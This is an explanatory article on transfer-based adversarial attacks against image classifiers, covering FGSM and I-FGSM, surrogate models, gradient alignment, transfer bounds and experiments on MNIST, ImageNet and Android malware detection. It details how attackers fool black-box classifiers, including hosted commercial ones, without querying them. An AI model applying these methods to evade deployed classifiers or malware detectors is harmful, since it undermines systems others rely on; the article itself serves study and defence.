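# Adversarial attacks that exploit shared input gradients across neural network classifiers

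## How can one classifier's gradient be used to fool another?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The same altered input often fools other classifiers too, which makes transfer attacks possible. The attacker finds a small change to a picture that makes their own neural network fail, then sends the changed picture to a different network whose workings they have never seen. Most transfer attacks find the change by computing a gradient, which shows how the network's error responds to each pixel. They seem to succeed because networks that have learned the same task tend to respond to small changes in similar ways. Researchers have studied this transfer between classifiers since 2013, mostly in image classifiers.

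### The input gradient and the perturbation budget

A classifier takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, x is a row of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network returns the class with the highest probability.

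Training adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, to lower a loss J(x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x when the true class is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. This loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training changes a classifier's weights while keeping the images fixed, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry for every colour value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes the input gradient just as efficiently.

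The attacker must also keep the change small, since anyone can make a classifier answer "cat" by pasting a cat into the image. The most common rule limits every entry of the perturbation δ to at most ε, the perturbation budget, in either direction. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. With ε = 16/255, a colour value that runs from 0 to 255 can move by at most 16 levels up or down, about 6 per cent of its range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept their experiments with printed and photographed images within this limit because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still use 16/255 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks.

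### One step, or many

Given the budget, which perturbation raises the loss most? For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a problem that anyone can solve, by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input near x. Write g for the input gradient at x. Then

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

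Each term of the sum depends on one entry of δ only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. A term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses up the whole allowance, that is, when δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Put the entries together and the result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Under a linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. If the n entries have an average absolute value of m, the rise is εmn, which grows with n even though the limit on each value's change stays the same. This accounts for much of what is odd about adversarial examples, because a hundred and fifty thousand changes, each too small to notice, all raise the loss. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because about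 half of its entries raise the loss and half lower it.

Logistic regression classifies an image by the value of a weighted sum of its pixels. For this kind of model, FGSM gives the worst possible perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25, where black is 0 and white is 1. That budget is large, but people could still read the digits.

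The loss of a deep network bends. The gradient at x may be a poor guide to the slope sixteen levels away, and a single long step can overshoot. The obvious remedy is to take short steps and compute the gradient afresh after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the "basic iterative method"; most later papers call it I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

The step size is α. After every step, the Clip operation keeps each value in the image within ε of its original and within the range from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to 16/255. If the signs of the gradient never changed, these ten steps would produce the same image as FGSM's single step, so any advantage of I-FGSM over FGSM comes from the curvature of the loss, which makes those signs change.

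Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong class in advance, the target class y*. This requires only a small change to the method. The attacker computes the loss for y* instead of y and subtracts the sign term, which lowers the loss for the target class. Targeted attacks are much harder. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with many closely related classes, an untargeted attack may succeed by making the network classify one breed of sled dog as another, which Kurakin and colleagues thought uninteresting. They instead targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image, so a successful attack might make it classify a dog as an aeroplane.

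### Attacking a classifier one cannot inspect

FGSM and I-FGSM need the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attacker with full access to the victim model, the classifier they want to fool, can run either method on it directly, which is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access, for example because the model is a commercial service they use over the internet.

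In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot compute the victim's input gradient uses a surrogate model, a classifier for the same task whose weights they have. They may train the surrogate or download a published one. They run FGSM, I-FGSM or a stronger method on it, using its loss and input gradient, and submit the resulting image to the victim. The attack is not guaranteed to work, but the image tends to raise the victim's loss if the two models' input gradients point in roughly the same direction. Researchers measure this similarity as the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

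Other black-box attacks query the victim with many versions of an image, using the scores or labels it returns to choose each new version. A transfer attack sends no trial versions, so the victim's operator has no series of unusual queries to detect and block.

The standard measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of perturbed images that the victim misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the target class. A success rate needs a baseline for comparison because classifiers also misclassify some unattacked images, and more when the images are noisy.

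### How researchers found and explained transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer between neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They trained three small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two learned from one half of the training images and the third from the other half, so it shared no training images with them. The researchers then used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change to each digit that would make a network mislabel it. Perturbed digits that fooled the first network every time also fooled the second 26.2 per cent of the time and the third 5.9 per cent. The smallest change that fools one network only just carries the image across that network's decision boundary, so it may not reach another network's boundary that lies slightly further away. Enlarging the perturbations from a standard deviation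 of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a 0-to-1 scale, raised the rates to 98 and 43 per cent. As a baseline, random noise of the larger size caused errors less than 3 per cent of the time.

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suggested that adversarial examples might occupy tiny pockets of the input space. Each pocket would be very improbable, but they would be scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image, much as a rational number lies near every real one. This fits the finding that ordinary test images are hardly ever adversarial, but it doesn't explain transfer well, because there is no obvious reason for two networks with different weights to have their pockets in the same places.

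Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions, not isolated pockets. If a network is nearly linear around an image, a perturbation in any direction sufficiently aligned with the gradient will fool it, provided the step is long enough. The regions of two networks can therefore easily overlap. To explain why they do, Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. Because learning generalises, a linear classifier learns about the same weights from different samples of the data, so the networks would also have similar weights and be vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions.

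The hypothesis predicts that different models will agree even on the wrong answer. To test this, the researchers computed adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier. When both models erred, the linear one chose the same wrong digit as the deep one 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing at random among the nine wrong digits. A radial-basis-function network, which responds to closeness to stored points and is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3 per cent of such cases. This gap favours the linear account, but 54.3 per cent is still high for a model meant to be the non-linear contrast. The researchers attributed this agreement to a linear component in that model's behaviour too, and acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every mistake that carries over between models.

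*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear functions, made of many flat pieces joined at edges, and the paper describes a way to find exactly which pieces a straight line through the input space crosses. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out the literal version, in which the network is one flat sheet from x to x′. But the number of edges doesn't measure how sharply the surface turns at them, and a surface with many shallow folds can keep roughly the same slope for a long way. To explain transfer, it is enough that the slope persists for some distance and that different networks have similar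 slopes.

By 2016 the phenomenon had become a practical attack. Szegedy's experiments assumed that the attacker had training data, but Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed very little. They started with 150 digits, or in another run with 100 that they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad, and had the victim network label them. They then trained their own network, called a substitute, on the labelled digits. Next they moved each digit a short way in the direction in which the substitute's output changed fastest, had the victim label the new images as well, and trained again on the larger set. After six rounds they ran FGSM on the substitute. The victim, which the company MetaMind had trained and hosted, misclassified 84.24 per cent of the resulting images, or 78.72 per cent when the substitute had started from the trackpad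 digits. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly five times 16/255. Still, the attack worked even though the trackpad substitute classified only 67 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly.

To find out why this worked, the same paper compared the signs of the two models' input gradients pixel by pixel. They were strongly correlated, especially in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Substitutes whose gradient signs matched the victim's on fewer pixels also produced attacks that transferred less well.

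A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), extended the attack to other kinds of victim, including decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Lacking a gradient does not protect them, because the attack needs only the surrogate's. Using 800 queries and a logistic regression as the surrogate, the researchers made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19 per cent of perturbed digits, and one hosted by Google 88.94 per cent. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which made it about the easiest possible target. Results varied widely between models of different kinds. The neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying at most about 12 per cent of the digits perturbed using any other kind of model and only 38.27 per cent of those perturbed using the network itself.

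These substitute attacks query the victim only to build the surrogate. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) considered the number of queries impractical for a dataset as large as ImageNet, and aimed to attack without querying the victim at all.

I-FGSM often transfers worse than FGSM, even though it follows the surrogate's loss more closely and is much the stronger attack on the surrogate itself. The linear account does not easily explain this, because if networks share the directions in which they are weak, one would expect the better attack on one network to be the better attack on another. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fools its surrogate, the image classifier ResNet-50, on 99.6 per cent of images, against 49.2 per cent for FGSM, but it fools another classifier, VGG-16, on only 36.5 per cent, against 54.6 per cent for FGSM.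 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had noticed the same reversal ten years earlier in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). The gap was clear when they counted only the images that had already fooled the surrogate, but it almost disappeared when they counted all the images. They suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the surrogate's particular weights, but did not pursue the matter.

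## Why do similar gradients make an attack transfer?

If iterative attacks overfit to their surrogate, then part of the surrogate's input gradient must be specific to that model, and the attack transfers through the part that the victim shares. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) measured the shared part by comparing how much a perturbation computed on the surrogate raises the victim's loss with how much the best perturbation an attacker could compute on the victim itself would raise it.

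### From two gradients to one ratio

Write v for the victim's input gradient at an image x, and s for the surrogate's. As in the derivation of FGSM, treat the victim's loss as a straight-line function near x:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·v

The rise in the victim's loss is the sum v₁δ₁ + … + vₙδₙ, written as the dot product δ·v. The attacker doesn't know v, so they maximise δ·s instead.

Demontis and colleagues worked this out for a budget on the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the perturbation: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Of all perturbations of length ε, the one that raises the surrogate's loss most points along s:

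δ = ε · s / ‖s‖₂

Insert this δ into the victim's loss, and the rise is ε(s·v)/‖s‖₂. A white-box attack would step along v and gain ε‖v‖₂. Dividing the first gain by the second gives

(s·v) / (‖s‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, or their gradient alignment. The budget cancels out, and so does the size of the surrogate's gradient. At an alignment of 1 the transfer attack is as good as a white-box attack. At 0 it leaves the victim's loss where it was, and below 0 it makes the victim more confident of the right answer.

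For an image of three pixels with s = (3, −1, 2) and v = (2, 1, 1), the dot product is 6 − 1 + 2 = 7 and the lengths are √14 and √6, so the ratio is 7/√84, or about 0.76. The transfer attack therefore achieves about three quarters of what the white-box attack would.

Most attacks on images limit the change to each pixel instead. The best step on the surrogate is then ε·sign(s), which raises the victim's loss by ε·sign(s)·v. The white-box attack gains ε‖v‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of v. The ratio becomes

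sign(s)·v / ‖v‖₁

For the same two gradients, sign(s) = (1, −1, 1), so the numerator is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, the denominator is 4 and the ratio is 0.50. The ratio is below 1 because the surrogate has the wrong sign for the second pixel, so the step at that pixel lowers the victim's loss by ε instead of raising it by ε. This mistake matters less under the L2 budget, because the surrogate's entry for that pixel is small and the step barely moves it, whereas a sign step moves every pixel equally far.

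More generally, the per-pixel ratio equals 1 − 2w, where w is the share of ‖v‖₁ on pixels where the two signs disagree (a quarter in the example). Papernot and colleagues compared gradient signs pixel by pixel, which comes close to measuring this. But counting matching signs gives every pixel the same weight, regardless of how strongly the victim responds to it.

### Three factors

Under an L2 budget, the rise in the victim's loss is ε times the length of the victim's gradient times the alignment. Demontis and colleagues took their first two factors from this product. For a given ε, the length of the victim's gradient determines the largest rise any attack can achieve, and the alignment is the fraction of that rise achieved with a particular surrogate.

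The third factor Demontis and colleagues identify is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input across different training sets. It doesn't appear in the product because it concerns how the attacker finds the perturbation when the surrogate's loss isn't linear. An iterative attack climbs the surrogate's loss surface until it reaches a peak. If the variance is high, retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of data would probably move that peak. The victim learned from yet another sample, so it is unlikely to have a peak in the same place. High variance is one form of the overfitting that Kurakin and colleagues suspected.

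### Handwritten digits and Android malware

To test the three factors, Demontis and colleagues first trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained the victims on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on another 5,900. The attacker perturbed 1,000 test digits without querying the victim, using L2 budgets of up to 5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers ran the experiment ten times on different splits of the data.

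The experiments used linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). The forests served only as victims because they have no gradient from which to build an attack. Each type had two versions with similar accuracy on clean digits, one weakly regularised and one strongly. Regularisation is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

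Within each type of classifier that has gradients, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and was easier to fool in a white-box attack. This comparison works only within a type, since the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

Strongly regularised surrogates produced digits that fooled other models more often on average than weakly regularised ones did, most visibly at a budget of 2, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. This fits the third factor, since attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose loss varied more between training sets. Demontis and colleagues explain that a weakly regularised model has a jagged loss surface with many peaks close to the original digit. The attack stops at one of these peaks after a small change, and the peak is often an accident of the training sample.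 On a smoother surface, the attack has to alter the digit more visibly, but the slope it follows is more likely to exist in the victim too.

The results for gradient alignment, measured on the unperturbed digits, also matched the derivation's prediction. Classifier pairs with higher alignment had more similar white-box and transfer perturbations, and the transfer attack came closer to the white-box attack in the errors it caused. Both correlations were statistically significant.

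Small perturbations easily fooled the random forests. In one tree, a node labelled a digit an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A tree's thresholds come from values in the data, so a threshold for a pixel that is nearly always black in one class is very close to black. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is bound to cross some of these thresholds.

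The second task was to recognise malware in Drebin, which contains about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is described by yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a given permission, and the researchers kept the 5,000 most informative. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, to keep the app harmful. This limit is an L1 budget, so the best attack changes only the features with the largest gradient entries. The main findings held here too, including the advantage of strongly regularised surrogates. The forests resisted the attacks much better, since changing a few features is unlikely to affect every tree.

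### Does a smoother surrogate always transfer better?

The neural networks in these experiments had two hidden layers, and both tasks had only two classes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied deep networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They smoothed their surrogates by adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs so that it resists them. Surrogates trained against small perturbations transferred better than ordinary ones, but those trained against large perturbations transferred worse, even though they were smoother still.

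Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. Larger training perturbations make the surrogate's loss smoother, but they also make its gradient less similar to that of a victim trained on ordinary images. The researchers suggest that strongly perturbed images no longer resemble natural ones, so the two models are in effect learning from different data. In support, they found that four common ways of altering the training images or labels, such as blending two images, all lowered the alignment and made the surrogate worse. Stronger alterations generally lowered the alignment more. Strong regularisation is therefore advisable only if it preserves the alignment.

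Two papers from late 2025 seem to contradict each other on how robustness affects transfer. According to *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained surrogates yield perturbations that work on many families of models, because such training makes a model rely on more general features. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by robustness, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and found no correlation between robustness and transfer. But the coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and with only ten models, values that size could be due to chance. A correlation coefficient would also miss the pattern Zhang and colleagues describe, where transfer first rises with robustness and then falls.

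### Why transfer can be one-sided

Perturbations computed on model A may fool model B far more often than perturbations computed on B fool A. The cosine can't explain this, since it is the same in both directions. The per-pixel ratio can explain a little of it. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.50 from s to v but 4/6, or 0.67, from v to s. A larger source of asymmetry is the size of the victim's gradient, because the same step raises the loss more in a steeper model.

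Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, tested this on pairs of small MNIST networks. Both networks in a pair started from the same random weights, but the researchers trained them to have gradients of different length. The flatter network always had a gradient length of 0.1. They attacked with I-FGSM and obtained these transfer rates:

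| Gradient length of the steeper network | Flat surrogate, steep victim | Steep surrogate, flat victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 1.0 | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| 3.0 | 78.3% | 27.8% |
| 5.0 | 75.7% | 17.6% |
| 7.0 | 76.8% | 14.3% |

From the second row on, the steep network is the easier victim, as the formula predicts. The trend down the columns is harder to explain. The formula predicts a constant rate in the right-hand column, because the victim is equally flat in every row and the surrogate's gradient length should cancel out. It predicts a rising rate in the middle column, because the victim grows steeper. Falling alignment between the two networks would explain both columns, and so would a more jagged loss surface in the steeper network, but Adam and colleagues varied only the gradient length and left alignment out of this comparison. Their budget of 1.0, which they call unconventionally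 large, is also far beyond the range where a straight-line estimate is reliable.

### Bounds on the probability of transfer

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved bounds on how often an attack transfers. They count a transfer when both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. They assume an L2 budget ε and two β-smooth losses, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd. A linear loss has β = 0, and a large β allows sharp bends. For an untargeted attack that fools the surrogate on at least a share 1 − α of images, the lower bound is

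P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (ηₛ + ηᵥ) − [ε(1 + α) − cₛ(1 − α)] / (ε − cᵥ) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − cᵥ)] · √(2 − 2R_min)

Here ηₛ and ηᵥ are the error rates of the surrogate and victim on clean images, and R_min is the lowest alignment at any input. The constant cₛ is roughly the distance a perturbation must move along the surrogate's gradient to change its answer on the easiest image, and cᵥ is roughly the same distance for the victim on the hardest image. Both include an allowance for curvature. The budget must exceed cᵥ. Only the last term depends on both models. It vanishes when their gradients always coincide and grows as they diverge, so the guaranteed transfer rate rises with alignment.

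The guarantee is weak. If the attacker holds an exact copy of the victim and fools it every time, the attack transfers for every correctly classified image. Yet the bound is zero or negative, because cₛ, a minimum over images, can't exceed cᵥ, a maximum, so the first of the two fractions is at least 1.

The upper bound needs two more assumptions: neither gradient is longer than B, and ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

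P(transfer) ≤ (ξₛ + ξᵥ) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²]

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on clean images. R_max is the highest alignment at any input, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong class on a clean image. The bounds for targeted attacks have the same form.

The square root comes from the angle θ between the two models' gradients. Any perturbation is at least θ/2 away from one of the gradients, so on that model it achieves at most cos(θ/2) = √((1 + R)/2) of its full effect. That model can be fooled only on images where its loss was already fairly high, and its average loss limits how many such images there are.

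This argument covers every perturbation, including one computed on both models at once. Orthogonal gradients, which have an alignment of 0, therefore lower the bound only slightly, reducing the bracketed factor that multiplies εB from 2 to 1.71. Adam and colleagues had made a similar point, that an attacker can harm both models by stepping along the average of their two orthogonal gradients.

Low alignment protects even less against transfer when the models are not smooth. A large β shrinks the denominator and loosens the upper bound, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. After a step of length ε, each gradient may have changed by as much as βε, and two gradients that were orthogonal at x may now point the same way. Yang and colleagues describe two decision boundaries that run arbitrarily close together but are perpendicular almost everywhere. Two fine sawtooth lines with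 their teeth out of step would have this property, and any perturbation that moves an input past the teeth of one line would also move it past those of the other.

They also trained CIFAR-10 ensembles, groups of networks that classify images jointly, with a penalty on gradient alignment alone. These classified 56.1 per cent of images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 0.02, but none under 50 steps of I-FGSM with a budget of 0.01. An ensemble also trained for smoothness classified 50.6 per cent correctly under the same I-FGSM attack. These were white-box attacks on whole ensembles, so they test transfer between members only indirectly. Still, the results are what one would expect if the alignment penalty alone made the members' gradients orthogonal at the images themselves but not a short distance away.

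For defenders with a single model, Demontis and colleagues recommended simpler, strongly regularised models, whose gradients are smaller. But Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that a less smooth model can resist transfer attacks better. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, lowering the learning rate, the size of the weight updates in training, made models less smooth and improved their robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 per cent. Against attacks that query the victim, raising the learning rate improved robustness by up to 28 per cent.

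Zimmer and Karame derive the first result from a version of the upper bound with a separate smoothness term for each model. In that bound, a less smooth victim directly raises the limit on transfer, so the derivation works only if the loss of smoothness also lowers the alignment enough to compensate. Their measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

### Where the straight-line estimate fails

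For a β-smooth loss, the error in the linear estimate is at most βε²/2. The predicted gain from transfer is εR‖v‖₂, where R is the alignment at x, so the prediction is reliable when βε is well below 2R‖v‖₂. This is hardest to achieve when alignment is low, because the predicted gain is small and even slight curvature can cause a larger error. Strong regularisation reduces curvature, which widens the range where the prediction is reliable.

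In an iterative attack, gradient alignment at x determines only the effect of the first step. The effect of each later step depends on the alignment at the point the attack has reached, and the surrogate's gradients determine the path to that point. If alignment falls along this path, I-FGSM can transfer worse than FGSM, even though both start from the same gradients.

A transfer attack can also do more damage than the linear estimate predicts. A cosine never exceeds 1, so in the linear account no transfer attack can beat a white-box attack. But Demontis and colleagues found some that did in experiments on poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input. The white-box attack probably stopped at a poor local maximum of the victim's jagged loss, while the transfer attack got past it because the surrogate's loss was smoother.

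The ratio compares increases in loss and doesn't measure how often an attack changes the victim's answer, which is the success rate. If a white-box attack could raise the victim's loss by ten times the amount needed to change its answer, a transfer attack with an alignment of 0.2 would still raise it by twice the amount needed. So for images with many thousands of pixels, a transfer attack can have a high success rate even when the cosine is low.

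## How similar are the gradients of different classifiers?

In Papernot and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the gradient signs of the surrogate and victim were strongly correlated. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared much larger networks trained on ImageNet and found that their gradients were almost orthogonal, though most of the attacks still transferred.

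### Orthogonal gradients, matching boundaries

Liu and colleagues used five published networks: three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They computed each network's input gradient on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, then averaged the cosine for every pair:

| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
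| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even the highest of these cosines, 0.04, corresponds to an angle of 87.7 degrees. Yet a single step along one network's gradient fooled the other networks on 75 to 93 per cent of the photographs. The step was large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23.5 levels out of 255, but random noise of the same size fooled the networks on only 14 to 33 per cent.

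Perturbations did not transfer best between the networks with the most similar gradients. Perturbations computed on ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-152 on 81 per cent of photographs, with a gradient alignment of 0.04, while perturbations computed on VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet on 93 per cent, with an alignment of only 0.02. Noise of this size also misled GoogLeNet more often than any other network, so its sensitivity probably accounts for some of the difference.

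The same researchers then compared the decision boundaries of five networks around one photograph of an anemone fish. They added varying amounts of two perturbations to the photograph: VGG-16's gradient and a random direction orthogonal to it. The resulting images form a plane in the input space, on which they drew the edge of the region where each network still recognised the fish. The five edges matched closely. All five regions, including those of the other four networks, were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

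The networks also often made the same mistakes. When a perturbation computed on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they chose the same one of the 999 wrong classes in 13 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found this kind of agreement on digits, where there are only nine wrong classes.

The boundary drawing covers one photograph and two of 150,528 dimensions, so it can't establish that the boundaries match everywhere. But it shows how two networks can share a weakness that is barely detectable from their gradients at the original image.

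### What a cosine of 0.02 is worth

In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to orthogonal. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along one of the directions, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of a unit vector along the other. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each is 1/n on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√n.

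For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and 1/√n is about 0.0026. The cosines in the table are 4 to 15 times as large. They are also averages over 100 photographs, which would typically be only about 0.00026 from zero if the gradients were unrelated. Real gradients concentrate on some parts and patterns of an image, which makes chance agreement larger than this calculation allows. But even if only 1 per cent of the dimensions counted, the average would typically be about 0.0026 from zero, well below the smallest cosine in the table, which is about 0.01. The gradients are therefore related, although they are nearly orthogonal.

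High dimension also makes the perturbation long. A sign perturbation changes each of the n colour values by ε, so its L2 length is ε√n. With ε = 16/255, this is 0.0627 × 388 = 24.3. If the perturbation has a cosine of 0.02 with the victim's gradient, its component along that gradient has length 0.02 × 24.3 = 0.49. To first order, the victim's loss rises as much as it would after an L2 step of length 0.49 along the gradient.

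This is an illustration, not a measurement. Liu and colleagues measured cosines between pairs of gradients, and taking the sign of a gradient changes its direction. But the calculation shows why the same cosine means different things on different datasets:

| Dataset | Values per image | Typical cosine by chance | L2 length of a sign perturbation with ε = 16/255 | Cosine needed for the effect of a 0.49 step |
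|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.036 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 24.3 | 0.02 |

A cosine of 0.04 between the gradients of two ImageNet networks is large enough to help an attacker, but the same value between two digit classifiers would be no more than chance. Part of the conflict between the digit experiments and the ImageNet cosines therefore comes from comparing numbers on different scales.

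A step of 0.49 may not be enough to change the classifier's answer. Liu and colleagues also computed much smaller perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, or an L2 length of roughly 1.8 to 2.4, and these fooled the surrogate on every photograph. They were not the smallest perturbations possible, so shorter ones might also have worked, but the comparison gives no reason to think that 0.49 would always suffice.

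These small perturbations mostly failed on the other networks, which still classified 84 to 100 per cent of the images correctly, as expected if the gradients are nearly orthogonal. Transfer became common only when the perturbations were about fifteen to twenty times larger, and at that size the gradient at the original image poorly approximates how the loss changes. If the losses were linear and the gradients equally long, a network whose gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with VGG-16's would have a decision boundary fifty times as far away as VGG-16's along VGG-16's gradient. The matching boundaries in the anemone fish drawing are inconsistent with that estimate.

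The drawing also suggests why small perturbations fail to transfer. VGG-16's region had a small hole where the network misclassified the fish, although it classified images further out correctly. The other four networks had no such hole. Liu and colleagues think small perturbations may land in holes like this, which are specific to one network, whereas larger ones reach the outer boundary that the networks share. In a more irregular case, shifting one photograph along VGG-16's gradient made ResNet-152 alternate between right and wrong answers, so that the step lengths that fooled it formed four separate intervals.

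More recent measurements also show transfer with little or no alignment. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 networks whose wiring follows a map of the fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks, two of each size. The average cosine between gradients was 0.14 for pairs of fly networks and −0.08 for pairs of convolutional networks of the same size. With a fixed perturbation budget, 61 per cent of attacks transferred between fly networks and 50 per cent between convolutional ones. Scaling the perturbations to each surrogate separately reversed the order, with 15 per cent transferring between fly networks and 29 per cent between convolutional ones. The convolutional figures rest on only 24 trials each, too few to rank the two families, but they evidently show that a negative cosine at the original image doesn't rule out transfer.

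Liu's five networks are all convolutional, so the cosines between their gradients don't measure how closely a convolutional network's gradient agrees with a vision transformer's. A vision transformer is a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### Counting the directions that two models share

A perturbation can fool a model without pointing exactly along the gradient. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues therefore counted how many mutually orthogonal perturbations fool a surrogate model, and how many of these also fool a victim model.

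Let g be the surrogate's gradient, ε the L2 budget and γ the rise in loss that changes the surrogate's answer. Under the straight-line estimate, a perturbation of length ε achieves this rise if its cosine with g is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂)

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient g and any set of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If k such directions all have a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so k can't exceed 1/α². Tramèr and colleagues prove that 1/α² such directions, rounded down, always exist unless the input has fewer dimensions. If a step along the gradient would raise the loss by five times the necessary amount, α is 0.2, and a step of the same length in any of 25 orthogonal directions would raise the loss enough.

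Since the attacker doesn't know γ exactly, the researchers tried several values. They tested the resulting perturbations on the network itself and kept the value that gave the most successes. They did this on MNIST with a budget of 5, first for two fully connected networks and then for two convolutional ones. They also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the successful directions span:

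| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Random perturbations that fool the surrogate | Random perturbations that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

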